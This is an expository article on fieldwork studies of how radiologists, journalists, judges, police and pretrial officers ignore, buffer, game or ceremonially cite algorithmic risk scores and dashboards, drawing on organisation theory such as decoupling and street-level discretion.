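# Professionals who ignore, buffer or rework algorithmic tools: what fieldwork shows

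## What the tools do and how fieldworkers study their use

Advisory tools are software that gives a professional a score, flag or ranking and leaves the decision to that person. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to find signs of disease on medical images, newsrooms to track what readers click on, and police departments to rank places or people for attention. Sociologists and management scholars have spent months at a time watching the intended users at work. They often report that these professionals use the tools little or not at all.

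The sociologist Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, where managers ordered audience-tracking software for every computer and encouraged writers to follow the traffic on their stories. One staff writer at a news site had the figures at hand but mostly ignored them. The writer told Christin that looking at them was "kind of stressful", according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*.

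### The tools

In a criminal court, the tool is usually a risk score, a number or category that estimates the chance of an event such as a new offence or a failure to appear for a hearing. It is based on the defendant's criminal history, socio-demographic details and some other variables. Developers use statistics to find which facts correlated with the event in past cases, and commonly turn the result into a points table that a court employee can fill in.

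In an invented example, a table gives two points for a recent missed court date (four for two or more), one for a pending charge and one for any earlier conviction. A defendant with one missed date and a pending charge gets three points out of a possible six. The developers have sorted the totals into bands, and three falls in "moderate" because 30 of every 100 past defendants with similar totals failed to appear. The judge receives the word "moderate", or a number on a short scale, among the other case papers. The 30 in 100 rate describes a group and does not settle whether this defendant belongs with the 30 or the 70. Private companies sell some of these tools and often keep the code secret, which is one source of opacity, meaning a user's practical inability to learn why a tool gave a particular result.

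Newsroom dashboards such as Chartbeat count the visitors to each article in real time and show the average time they spend on it and its likes and shares on social media. The dashboards make no forecasts, and their advice is implicit. An editor who sees a story high on the list may conclude that the site should run more like it. Reading the screen takes no statistical training, so difficulty is probably not why writers avoid it.

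Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe a tool that chest radiologists at a large American teaching hospital use when searching CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. A single scan can show hundreds of small white circles that are only normal tissue or bone. The radiologist reads the scan and reaches a view, then clicks an icon to see the software's first result, a circle marking a precise spot on the image. The software uses neural networks, programs that developers train on large sets of past cases. It gives no reasons, so a radiologist who had dismissed that spot as a blood vessel isn't told why the software marked it. Two other departments had similar tools, one for breast cancer on mammograms and one for estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray.

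In all these settings a person makes the final decision, but for different reasons. The law gives bail and sentencing decisions to a judge. The hospital, following regulatory guidelines, deployed the CT tool as an "aid" for use after the radiologist's independent judgment. Radiologists also answer for the diagnosis, and one told Lebovitz and colleagues, "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". In the newsrooms, writers keep the choice only because of custom and because managers prefer encouragement to orders. Organisations also hope to gain from combining experts and software, which they assume have different strengths.

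According to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years, but the profession has kept growing. How to divide the work remains unsettled. In July 2025 the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar called for a clear separation between the roles of software and radiologists. Rajpurkar described his field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

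### How an ethnography is done

Researchers can study what a tool does by starting from its code or through ethnography, which involves long observation of people at work, usually together with interviews and documents. In a 2020 article on method, Christin reports doubts about starting from the code among scholars who no longer think of algorithms as neatly bounded technical objects.

Fieldworkers need a hospital to let them sit behind its doctors, and the doctors have to tolerate it. Lebovitz and colleagues prepared from late 2018 by attending radiology conferences and vendors' events. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing in the three departments. They studied 40 radiologists and took detailed notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, which they typed up and filled out each day after leaving. The radiologists also taught trainees and talked them through their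 reasoning, so the researchers could hear much of the thinking that is normally silent. They also watched diagnoses made without the AI tool, for instance during technical outages, for comparison. In 33 interviews, 21 of them informal ones during work or short breaks, they asked about what they had just seen. They also collected medical notes, sketches, regulatory filings and vendors' documents. American regulators do not let a clinical system keep learning after approval, and the software stayed the same throughout the study.

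Researchers turn their notes into findings by coding, which means attaching short labels to passages, comparing the passages under each label, and revising the labels as they go. In the hospital study, early rounds of coding found widespread doubt and double-checking, and frequent confusion about AI results, so the researchers went back to examine those moments more closely. They came to distinguish "pausing to consider AI results" from "quickly disregarding AI results", then ruled out several explanations for the difference. The three tools were similar in design and in the high performance that their vendors reported, senior and junior radiologists used them in similar ways, and attitudes toward AI hardly varied. The researchers then settled on an explanation in the diagnostic practices themselves.

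Fieldworkers usually stop collecting data when new observations add no new themes, a point called saturation. The researcher decides when that point has been reached, and readers without access to the field notes have to take the decision largely on trust.

The same study shows what observation adds to usage statistics. All the radiologists clicked to display the AI result, so a manager with a log of clicks would have seen full use in all three departments. The observers found that the chest radiologists regularly worked the result into their judgment, while radiologists in the other two departments mostly ignored it. A record of overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation, would help somewhat. But it wouldn't show whether the tool influenced the radiologists who agreed with it, since a radiologist whose report matches the circle may have found the nodule before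 the circle appeared. Similarly, a log with no clicks doesn't show whether the person objects to the tool, is short of time or has never learned where the icon is.

These studies also have weaknesses. They can establish that a behaviour happens, and how, but forty radiologists in one hospital cannot show how common it is in radiology, and Christin's five newsrooms and four courts cannot show this for journalism or criminal justice. Comparing departments within one hospital does at least keep the organisation, city and year the same. Organisations with the most to hide probably don't let a researcher in for ten months, and people who agree to interviews may be the ones with strong opinions. Being watched may also lead a doctor to study the AI result for longer than she would alone, or to make a show of independence from it. This effect should weaken over a long stay, since few people keep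 up a performance for months, but nobody can measure what remains. Finally, an observer who sees a radiologist dismiss a circle cannot tell from that whether the patient had cancer.

Some studies of these tools rest on interviews alone. Interviewers can reach many more workplaces for the same money, and interviews may well be the better method for studying reasons and feelings. But people's accounts of their own behaviour are often imprecise, so it matters whether a researcher also observed them at work. The news writer spoke of not looking at the statistics "obsessively", which could describe someone who never opens the dashboard or someone who opens it most mornings. A former prosecutor told Christin of a preference for "actual behaviors" over risk tools, but that remark alone doesn't establish what the prosecutor did when a file included a score. In the hospital study, radiologists in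 all three departments held similar attitudes to AI but differed in practice, a difference that an interviewer who asked only about attitudes would probably have missed.

### Decoupling, buffering and discretion

Organisation theorists had been describing gaps between official procedure and actual work for decades, so researchers who found tools going unused already had terms for it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why modern organisations have so much formal structure, meaning offices, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that tie them together. The usual answer was that complex work needs coordination and formal structure supplies it. But earlier researchers had repeatedly found people breaking the rules and decisions not being carried out, so coordination could not be the whole explanation.

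Meyer and Rowan's alternative explanation was that organisations adopt techniques to gain legitimacy. Society comes to take certain professions, programmes and techniques for granted as the rational way of doing things, and Meyer and Rowan's examples already included data processing. They called these beliefs myths because people accept them without asking whether they work in the case at hand, though a myth in this sense may be true. An organisation that adopts the accepted techniques looks "appropriate, rational, and modern", protects itself against claims of negligence, and finds it easier to attract resources and survive, whether or not the techniques improve the work.

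The rules cause trouble because they are general and may not fit a particular case, as when a conventional treatment makes little sense for a patient. If managers enforced the rules and inspected the work closely, they would only create a record of the mismatch. An organisation loses support if it rejects the rules or admits that they do not fit. Promising reform does not help either, because it concedes that the present structure is wrong. Meyer and Rowan described decoupling as the way out, meaning a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what its members do. Managers keep the structure, inspect lightly and delegate the work to professionals, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. In their example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

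They did not regard this as fraud. They thought good faith might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts out of an awkward situation, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse. Their article is theoretical, setting out a chain of propositions and suggesting ways to test them. Forty years later, Christin's *Algorithms in practice* applied the term "decoupling" to algorithms in newsrooms and courts.

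The concept of buffering is a decade older and began with factories. Lynn (2005), in *Organizational Buffering*, traces it to a 1967 book by James D. Thompson, who saw a paradox in organisations needing internal stability to be efficient but also needing to change to keep up with the outside world. Thompson pictured an organisation as layers around a technical core, typically an assembly line. Specialists in purchasing, marketing and law stockpile, forecast and sort what comes in, and managers set the pace of change, so that any shock is manageable by the time it reaches the line. Nickols (2019), in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, reproduces the proposition that organisations "seek to seal off their core technologies from environmental influences". Lynn gives the example of a confectioner who keeps butterfat in reserve against a shortage.

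Meyer and Rowan and their successors applied the idea to schools and hospitals, where the disturbance is a social expectation rather than a late delivery, and administrators absorb it so that staff can get on with their work. Thompson's version is well known but has little evidence behind it. Lynn counted only five direct empirical studies of whether buffers soften outside turbulence, and the three cleanest gave mixed results. Critics since 1980 have argued that buffers raise costs and make employees less sensitive to what customers want. Research on algorithms uses the term differently again. Thompson's managers helped to shield the core, but here professionals shield themselves from their own managers and the tools those managers bring in. They may drag their feet (delay, skip or minimally comply with required use), game the tool by adjusting inputs or behaviour to get the result they want,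 or criticise it openly.

Professionals who do this are often protecting their discretion, the room to decide a case by their own judgment. The political scientist Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, located it in the daily work of police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. He called them street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal with citizens constantly, have considerable independence on the job and can greatly affect citizens' lives. That independence includes discretion in making decisions and extends to an official's general manner toward people. His later book, *Street Level Bureaucracy*, added welfare departments and legal services offices, and described their workers' "wide discretion" over benefits and sanctions.

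Lipsky describes street-level bureaucrats as working with too little time and information, sometimes under threat, while the public expects them both to treat everyone alike and to treat each case on its merits. They cope through routines and shortcuts that mainly protect themselves. Lower-court judges with huge backlogs set bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background, and police officers were often lenient with the penitent and harsh with the disrespectful. A risk score seems well suited to an overloaded judge because it supplies information quickly and treats like cases alike. But it serves only the duty to treat everyone alike. On Lipsky's account, a judge who sets the score aside may be considering the merits of the case or may just be keeping to an old shortcut.

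Lipsky's concept of street-level bureaucracy needs some care when applied to other kinds of work. A reporter is not a public employee, and a radiologist may go all day without meeting a patient. Discretion has also changed since 1969. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, a later reply to Lipsky that draws mainly on school teachers and social workers, separates discretion over rules, tasks and values, and argues that professionals have much less power to make their own rules than they once did.

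The views below differ on what it means when a trained professional does not use the tool. It may mean that the organisation bought the tool for appearances, that the professional is protecting their discretion, or that nobody could check the result. Many laboratory researchers, who measure how far a person's estimate moves toward the advice, would call non-use a mistake.

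## The view that organisations adopt tools for show

The case for reading non-use as decoupling rests mainly on Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017). She studied three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York, where she interviewed reporters and editors. She also studied three American courts and one French court, on which she had been gathering material since 2015, and interviewed judges, defence attorneys, probation officers and others.

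The newsroom half has more fieldwork behind it than the court work, which had been going for only about two years when the article appeared. In a post on an LSE blog (2015), Christin described following web journalists and editors through their days, listening to what they said about traffic, reading their exchanges on Twitter and then interviewing them repeatedly. She also read emails and archives, and ran a statistical analysis of what made articles succeed online. Her later book, *Metrics at Work* (2020), draws on more than a hundred interviews with journalists.

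### What managers said and what staff did

The makers of newsroom dashboards promised that detailed knowledge of readers would transform what journalists chose to write. Supporters of risk scores made a more public-spirited promise. With jails overcrowded and Americans becoming more aware of racial bias at every step of criminal justice, they said that a tool that reliably identified low-risk defendants would let judges release them. Christin writes that managers and executives in both settings liked to stress how data-driven, modern and rational their organisations were. Forty years earlier, Meyer and Rowan had used nearly the same words to describe how organisations try to appear.

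In daily practice, however, some newsroom staff ignored the software on principle, as Stanford News reported, and many judges and prosecutors did not use their risk scores.

Most of the argument's strength comes from comparing the two settings, because the obvious explanation for non-use in each fails in the other. A judge might ignore a risk score because a private company keeps the formula secret, but writers also ignored reader counts, which involve no secret formula. Writers might ignore traffic figures out of distaste for commerce, which can hardly be a judge's reason. In both settings, management gains by looking data-driven and cannot easily inspect the daily decisions of skilled staff. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling under these conditions.

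But they also share a strong tradition of professional independence, so the comparison alone can't distinguish managers who only wanted to appear to use the tools from managers who wanted them used but couldn't get their staff to do so.

### Foot-dragging, gaming and open critique

Foot-dragging, one of the three buffering strategies that Christin identified, can be as simple as a writer not opening the dashboard. It can be harder to see in a court, because somebody else prepares the score whether or not the judge reads it. Garrett and Monahan, who surveyed Virginia judges for *Judging Risk* (2020), quote one who paid "very little attention" to the risk worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics". Anyone checking that judge's files would still find the worksheet there.

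In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Esthappan (2024) describes earlier research on gaming in the courts, in which officers adjusted what they entered until the result matched their own view of the person. With the invented points table from the previous section, an officer who trusted a defendant with one missed court date and a pending charge could record the absence as excused. This would lower the total from three points to one, and perhaps the band from "moderate" to "low".

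The newsrooms offer no clear equivalent to the officer, who keeps the tool at a distance by adjusting the score to fit a judgment already made. A writer who sharpens a headline to raise the count is changing her work to suit the metric, as the dashboard's makers hope she will. Christin (2014) noted that many publications were introducing bonuses based on traffic, which would reward such headlines. This kind of gaming is better evidence of a metric's influence over writers than of buffering against it.

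The courts again provide better evidence of open critique than the newsrooms. Many people who work in the courts question the reliability of commercially made tools. The former prosecutor who preferred to look at behaviour also told Christin that "the output is only as good as the input", and called the input controversial. The newsroom staff who avoided the software on principle are a weaker example, because a person can act on a principle without ever raising it with a manager. Criticising a tool to a visiting sociologist also carries little risk, so criticism at a staff meeting, in front of the person who bought the tool, would be stronger evidence.

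These strategies fit awkwardly with the idea that organisations adopted the tools for show. On Meyer and Rowan's account, managers protect the work by not looking at it closely, so their staff have no reason to drag their feet. A writer who takes care to avoid the dashboard, or an officer who adjusts the entries, behaves as though somebody wants the tool used. A lasting gap between adoption and practice can therefore arise because managers are content with the appearance of use, or because they want staff to use the tool and fail to get them to. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what managers did when they learned that staff ignored the tool, and fieldwork that follows the staff gives little evidence of this.

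### Where newsrooms and courts differ

Christin found the similarities surprising but did not claim that they were complete. One difference is that courts earn nothing from risk scores, whereas money is a recurring theme in her writing on journalism. In 2014 she described journalism as both a public good and a commodity, and Stanford News (2018), reporting on another of her studies, noted that traffic figures are an important factor in online advertising for most American news sites.

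A news site can therefore have a use for its numbers even if no writer looks at them, and one employee's unopened dashboard is weak evidence of why the company bought it. For the 2018 study, according to The Society Pages, Christin spent several weeks at each of two news sites, one in New York and one in Paris, shadowing the journalists. The New York editors made significant decisions based on metrics, while their staff writers were fairly unconcerned about them. In Paris, the editors were ambivalent about metrics and the writers fixated on them.

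Neither organisation seems to have adopted its tool for show. In New York, the writers could ignore the figures partly, perhaps, because their editors were dealing with them, which is closer to a division of labour than to decoupling. In Paris, the people who should have been buffering watched the figures most closely. Christin also told the university's news service that having such figures "really changes hierarchies between journalists", which a purely ceremonial tool would not do.

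Caitlin Petre, who studied metrics in journalism for the Tow Center, found similar variety within one city. Gawker Media, a group of news and gossip sites, focused intently on its metrics, while they were more peripheral at *The New York Times*. A researcher might therefore have written about decoupling after visiting only the *Times*, but not after visiting only Gawker.

Mistakes are also easier to catch in a newsroom dashboard than in a court's risk score. A writer can check the dashboard's figure against her own sense of how a story did, but a judge may never learn whether the score was right. If anything, a court should find it easier than a news site to keep a tool that does nothing, because nobody loses income and errors don't visibly accumulate.

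### A risk tool that satisfied a mandate

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool comes closer to Meyer and Rowan's description than anything in the newsrooms. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), the state legislature in 2010 required a risk assessment tool for sentencing, and the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission took most of a decade to produce one. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile. Community groups and civil liberties lawyers feared that the tool would reproduce racial bias. Probation officers called it "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources".

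The Commission responded by removing the most controversial parts one by one. An earlier version showed the judge the defendant's score and where it fell among other people's. The version that reached the courts in July 2020 still adds up points for age, gender, past convictions and a few other facts, to a total between 0 and 18, but the judge sees only a small text box. The box shows "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" if the risk is in between. The judge is supposed to take "Additional Information" as a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, which gives background on the defendant. The Commission hoped these reports would help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison.

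Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former members of the Commission's staff. Two of the judges said they consulted the tool regularly, but neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. The others ignored it. They already had their own habits, and some ordered a report for every trial case while others almost never did. They also said that the reports rarely changed a sentence, so the tool was meant to change a step that judges did not want to change and that made little difference. The Commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

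Pruss's sample was small, as only 15 of the 86 judges she approached (17%) took part. The volunteers probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues did, and some judges declined because they knew nothing about this one, so the real rate of use is more likely to be below her figures than above them. Pruss says she has taken part in campaigns against this kind of technology, but the Commission's figures agree with her central finding.

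The case fits the decoupling reading. An outside authority demanded the tool, and Commission staff told Pruss that the law obliged them to go ahead despite the criticism. The finished tool satisfies the mandate while giving, in her words, "the false impression that some evidence-based measure has been taken". Judges did not need to stall, because the recommendation appears automatically on a form they receive anyway.

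The people who built the tool do not seem to have been putting on a show, however. The Commission asked researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to audit it, adopted two of their recommendations and announced six months of training for judges. The audit's projections assumed that judges would follow the tool completely, which would be an odd assumption if they were expected to ignore it. A probation officer described the Commission as "trying to make certain groups happy", which may be a better explanation. The Commission gave way to critics on one feature after another until little remained for a judge to use, so the tool's opponents were partly responsible for how little it offered. At least one community organiser who had opposed the tool welcomed the final version as much less damaging than the earlier ones. This is compatible with Meyer and Rowan's argument, which does not require anyone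 to be insincere, but it means that "adopted for show" describes the result better than it describes anyone's motives.

### Early, badly managed or uneven

Pruss herself mostly blames organisational causes, including the weakened tool, the counties' different habits with reports, and the way information reaches judges. Several judges asked her to show them where on the form the recommendation was. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another was attending an online training session during hers. Commission staff said that the pandemic had derailed their information campaign.

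Better management might not have fixed these problems, though they look like management failures. Four judges in the study were knowledgeable advocates of risk assessment, but only one of them consulted the tool regularly, and it had never changed that judge's practice. Some of the four worked in counties where probation officers already included a fuller assessment, developed in Ohio, in their reports. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk tools liked the Commission's version well enough but found the Ohio one "shinier and faster". Four judges are too few to settle much, but their experience suggests that training would not have made the tool useful to them, because it gave them no new information. Their liking for the Ohio assessment is also evidence against any general claim that courts adopt risk scores only for appearance.

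Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation of Kentucky's pretrial tool, as Esthappan summarises it, found that judges' use rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when the officials' initial support faded. The tool's newness can't explain this decline, because use should have grown as judges got used to it. Adoption was more than ceremonial for a while, since judges responded when officials pushed. Decoupling may often develop only after a tool's champions have moved on. Fieldworkers who visited the same court in the second and sixth years could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

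Of these objections to the ceremonial reading, the uneven response to the tools is the hardest to answer. In Virginia, Garrett and Monahan found that a strong majority of judges agreed that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending, while a sizeable minority were very uncomfortable with doing so. A strong majority also said that their jurisdictions lacked adequate alternatives to prison. If a judge believes a low score but has nowhere else to send the defendant, the records will look the same as if the judge had never read it. In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said that they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% that their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. These are self-reports, and judges can agree with a score without using it, but the figures are hard to reconcile with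 the claim that courts buy scores and nobody uses them.

### Ceremony inside the hearing

In Esthappan's own fieldwork, individual judges rather than organisations used the tools for show, which complicates the view further. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. The fieldwork also included interviews with lawyers and pretrial officers and 50 hours of observation in one of the courts. Esthappan began by assuming that judges would either welcome risk scores or dismiss them, but dropped the assumption after finding that the same judges did both.

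Most of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions, which the article calls a "ceremonial nod". When a decision went against the score, the judge would say "despite the risk score" and add a few perfunctory words about the case. One judge used a standard script to rule on six cases in half an hour. In the seventh, she interrupted a public defender who was citing a low score to argue for release, and ordered detention because the defendant had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine.

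In Meyer and Rowan's theory, the organisation puts on a show for outsiders and lets its professionals get on with the work. Here the professionals themselves use the score for show, in open court, and benefit from doing so. The judges feared newspaper stories about a released defendant who went on to hurt someone, and in two of the four counties they had to stand for re-election. A score gave them a way to justify their decisions, and one judge admitted citing it to defend a decision that a victim opposed. On this account the score matters a good deal, although it may not have influenced the decision.

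Esthappan argues that the effect is mainly to legitimise punishment, since judges face no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggests. That part of the argument has less support. The judge who cited the score against a victim's wishes did so to justify leniency, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically capture how these practices affect release outcomes.

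Some judges used the scores for more than show. Another judge said that when he rushed into court unprepared, he opened the file to the page with the score and went by that. One of his colleagues in the study looked only at very high and very low scores, because middling ones matched what she would have guessed. Trust also varied between courts, and was lowest in the southern county, where the judges hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores.

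## The view that professionals set scores aside to protect their discretion

Some managers press their staff to use predictive tools and the staff still resist, which is hard to explain if the tools were adopted for show. Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, found that police officers and lawyers resented predictive software because they feared it would devalue their experience and give managers a new way to watch them.

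### Police officers and lawyers facing similar software

The article combines ethnographies of a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin, did her police fieldwork with the Los Angeles Police Department between 2013 and 2018. She interviewed officers, rode along in their cars and took part in the department's daily work, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020) of her book *Predict and Surveil*. The department's software included PredPol, which forecasts where property crimes will happen, and police also used data to pick out individuals and support investigations. Court staff had several risk tools and a digital case management system.

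Supporters of the software in both places described algorithms as more objective and more efficient than "gut feelings". An officer with long experience of a neighbourhood could easily take that as criticism of his own judgment. The underlying fear is of what researchers call deskilling, in which a tool takes over decisions that used to need experience, so that the experience counts for less.

Some professionals fear that a tool will also be used to monitor them. Software that sends police officers to a street, for example, can also let their managers check whether they went. In her Pennsylvania study, Pruss uses the term "function creep" for tools that are also put to use for managerial control. She reports that Brayne and Christin found resistance strongest in such cases.

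Professionals in both places resisted by foot-dragging and by data obfuscation, that is, withholding, blurring or swamping the data that a system needs to work or to monitor its users. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, cites earlier research on the police in which some officers ignored the software's "hot spot" recommendations and some interfered with the antennae on their patrol cars so that managers could not hear their conversations. An officer who ignores a hot spot is following his own judgment about where to patrol, but one who interferes with an antenna is avoiding monitoring by his managers, and he might do so even if he thinks the forecasts are excellent.

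Police officers came under more direct pressure to use the software, while legal professionals could ignore it without consequences. Brayne and Christin link the difference to hierarchy and to how closely managers oversee the work. A superior who wants patrol officers to follow the forecasts can ask why a car was somewhere else, but most judges have nobody above them who reviews their daily bail decisions. The Intercept (2020) reports that Kentucky has no oversight of how judges use pretrial scores and no penalty for ignoring them. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) notes that an earlier version of California's bail bill would have made it slightly harder for judges to depart from the recommendation, by requiring written reasons whenever a release decision did so.

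Some professionals feared surveillance through tools they could safely ignore, perhaps partly because a score stays in the file, where somebody could later compare it with the decision. Esthappan, summarising the research on courts, writes that judges in one southern courtroom saw scores as a way of overseeing their discretion and therefore ignored them. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* reports that 33% of judges counted the loss of judicial discretion as a weakness of such tools, as did 29% of prosecutors and 25% of public defenders. The discretion at stake isn't the lawyers' own, so at least some of the objection must come from a view about how courts should decide, rather than from judges guarding their own position.

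The study compares one police department with one court. Because police and lawyers differ in training, status and tools as well as in how closely managers watch them, it cannot isolate the effect of oversight. Later research on the police supports part of the account but does not show that fear is the motive. *The uberization of policing* describes officers' ongoing struggle to decide how far to trust and use predictions, and *Algorithmic crime prevention* finds that officers' discretion still shapes daily use.

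Officers' resistance does not seem to be why Los Angeles stopped using the software either. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that the police department dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, after years of local opposition and national criticism over racial bias and civil liberties.

### Discretion that moves out of sight

Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools displace discretion to parts of the organisation that are less visible to outsiders and harder to hold to account. Advocates of these tools expect them instead to reduce the role of personal judgment.

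Riley studied pretrial officers, who interview people in jail soon after arrest, work out their risk scores and report to the judge. Riley interviewed 74 people, first 26 supervisors and data analysts across 11 states and then 48 people in Virginia, most of them pretrial officers or supervisors. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions, shadowing officers and attending bail hearings. Virginia suited the study because all 35 of its pretrial agencies use the same instrument under the same state department, so differences between them are more likely to come from the people doing the scoring.

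A Virginia officer awards points for facts about the defendant, such as criminal history, employment and history of drug abuse. The total gives a risk level. The officer then looks up the risk level and the type of charge in a grid called the Praxis, which gives a recommendation to release or detain. The facts that go into the score are not always clear. One officer told Riley that a defendant counted as employed if he worked 20 hours a week. A colleague in the same agency put the threshold at 30 hours and said that odd jobs did not count. A defendant with a regular job of 25 hours a week could therefore count as employed or unemployed depending on which officer came to the jail.

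Drug history leaves even more room for interpretation. The state's manual mentions treatment "in the past" without specifying a time period. One officer looked for convictions, counselling or failed tests, while another, in a different jurisdiction, relied on what defendants told her in conversation.

Some officers also change the answers on purpose. One said of defendants on the border between recommendations for and against release, "I will go back and play with it". The officer would change the entries for employment or drugs to see whether the result moved, which it usually didn't. When it did, the officer kept the change only if it seemed legitimate.

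Virginia also lets officers override the recommendation openly by entering their own in the state's case system, with a short written justification for the court. State guidelines say that officers should not do this in more than 15% of cases, but they can get round the limit by describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report without entering an override. Supervisors can count formal overrides, whereas a generous or strict answer on employment is recorded only as an answer. The state did question one officer who used overrides freely, but it did not sanction him.

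The officers' reasons varied. Some believed that people with drug addictions were safer in jail, although the tool estimates the chance of rearrest or a missed hearing, not harm to oneself. Others worried about blame. One officer never recommended bond for people charged with sex offences against children, even those without a record, because of the "optics". Another preferred to recommend detention in rape cases and "let the judge override me", a use of discretion that protects the agency and works against the defendant.

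Jail staff can also affect whether a defendant gets a score. In Virginia, the score requires an interview, which happens only if jail staff bring the defendant to the pretrial officer. Pretrial officers suspected some guards of reporting that defendants had declined when the guards merely wanted to avoid the trouble. A public defender told Riley that when there is no interview, courts hold the defendant's supposed lack of cooperation against him.

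Tighter rules don't necessarily remove this discretion. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that needs no interview, which makes the scoring more uniform. But the state's Supreme Court directs officers to write reports on each defendant's finances, past conduct and history of drug or alcohol abuse, and officers can use these to persuade a judge to depart from the score. Riley suggests that standardising the scoring may only move the variation to a later stage.

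Riley gives strong evidence of where discretion now sits, but weaker evidence that the tools moved it there. Pretrial officers probably exercised judgment before they had a points table, and Riley did not compare their work before and after. The tool may have changed how their judgment looks to others more than how much of it they use. A judge who reads a risk level, unlike one who reads an officer's opinion, may not know that it depended on somebody's view of odd jobs. "Displace" fits better where a tool has taken a decision away from a judge, and in Virginia the judge still makes the decision.

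Pruss found unexpected support for the claim in Pennsylvania. In counties where probation officers include the more detailed Ohio assessment in their pre-sentence reports, judges told her that those officers have enormous discretion over what goes into the reports. In one county the reports even recommend a sentence.

### Judges who use a score when it helps them

The pretrial judges in Esthappan's study kept their discretion in the courtroom and, on Esthappan's account, used the scores to expand it. The study covered one county each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West, chosen partly for convenience and partly for their differing politics and risk tools. Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in those courts (44%), a high share for a group that seldom agrees to research. The video interviews averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also interviewed 11 pretrial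 officers, 18 public defenders and 17 prosecutors to put the judges' accounts in context.

Court staff said the hearings last from 30 seconds to fifteen minutes, and five minutes was the most common answer. The pretrial officer presents the score, the prosecutor and defender summarise the evidence, and the judge chooses between detention, release with conditions such as bail or electronic monitoring, and release on a promise to return. Esthappan argues that judges face conflicting demands when they make this choice. They have to get through the list of cases, follow the law and answer to the public. Each demand gives them a different test of whether a decision is legitimate, meaning that others will accept it as proper.

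Judges turned to the scores when time or information ran short. In three of the four counties, they described a shortage of public defenders, which meant that some defendants represented themselves and judges lacked facts they needed. One judge had championed the tool in his court because he found it neutral. He placed the score "right down the middle" between a prosecutor who calls the defendant dangerous and a defender who calls him a churchgoer.

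Judges set the scores aside when a case seemed more or less serious than its score indicated. By law, they are supposed to impose the least restrictive conditions that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. One judge described a 62-year-old charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack. The score was high because of a long criminal record, and the pretrial officers recommended the maximum conditions or electronic monitoring, but she refused. Another judge worried that some tools gave too much weight to unemployment or not finishing school, which are more common in some populations and do not make a person dangerous. Judges also overrode low scores because the tools leave out facts such as juvenile records, victims and weapons.

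One judge followed the score when she was inclined to release someone without bail, because it drew on far more data than her instinct did. In other cases she treated it like the lines on a road, which a driver should stay within but sometimes has to cross. She compared using it to driving a Tesla on autopilot with her hands on the wheel. Her rule gave the score the most authority when she was already inclined to be lenient.

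Legitimacy matters most to this argument when judges face public scrutiny. Judges in the southern county spoke of a rule named after the local newspaper, which one of them defined as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow". *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* suggests that a low score partly protects judges from blame when they release someone. It describes a murder in San Francisco that followed a release recommended by a risk tool. The public blamed the technology, although the judge remained legally accountable. But scores do not remove judges' fear of publicity. Esthappan cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became more likely to make harsher decisions than the scores recommended after a prominent event, such as when a released defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime.

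The professionals Brayne and Christin studied saw the score as a threat to their authority, while the judges Esthappan studied often found it useful for defending theirs. The professionals could keep their discretion by ignoring the score, and the judges could keep theirs by deciding when to mention it.

Esthappan interprets this selective use as strategic, but some of it has a simpler explanation. If a tool does not take weapons into account, a judge who sets aside a low score because of a gun is using the tool as advice, presumably as its designers intended. Strategy would better explain the pattern if judges followed scores in some cases and ignored them in otherwise similar ones, depending on how the decision would look. Interviews cannot establish whether they do, because a judge who bends to public opinion is likely to describe the decision as a view of the case. The study by Angelova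 and her colleagues comes closer, because an unrelated arrest gives a judge no information about the defendant in front of her.

### A tool that gave judges little to fear

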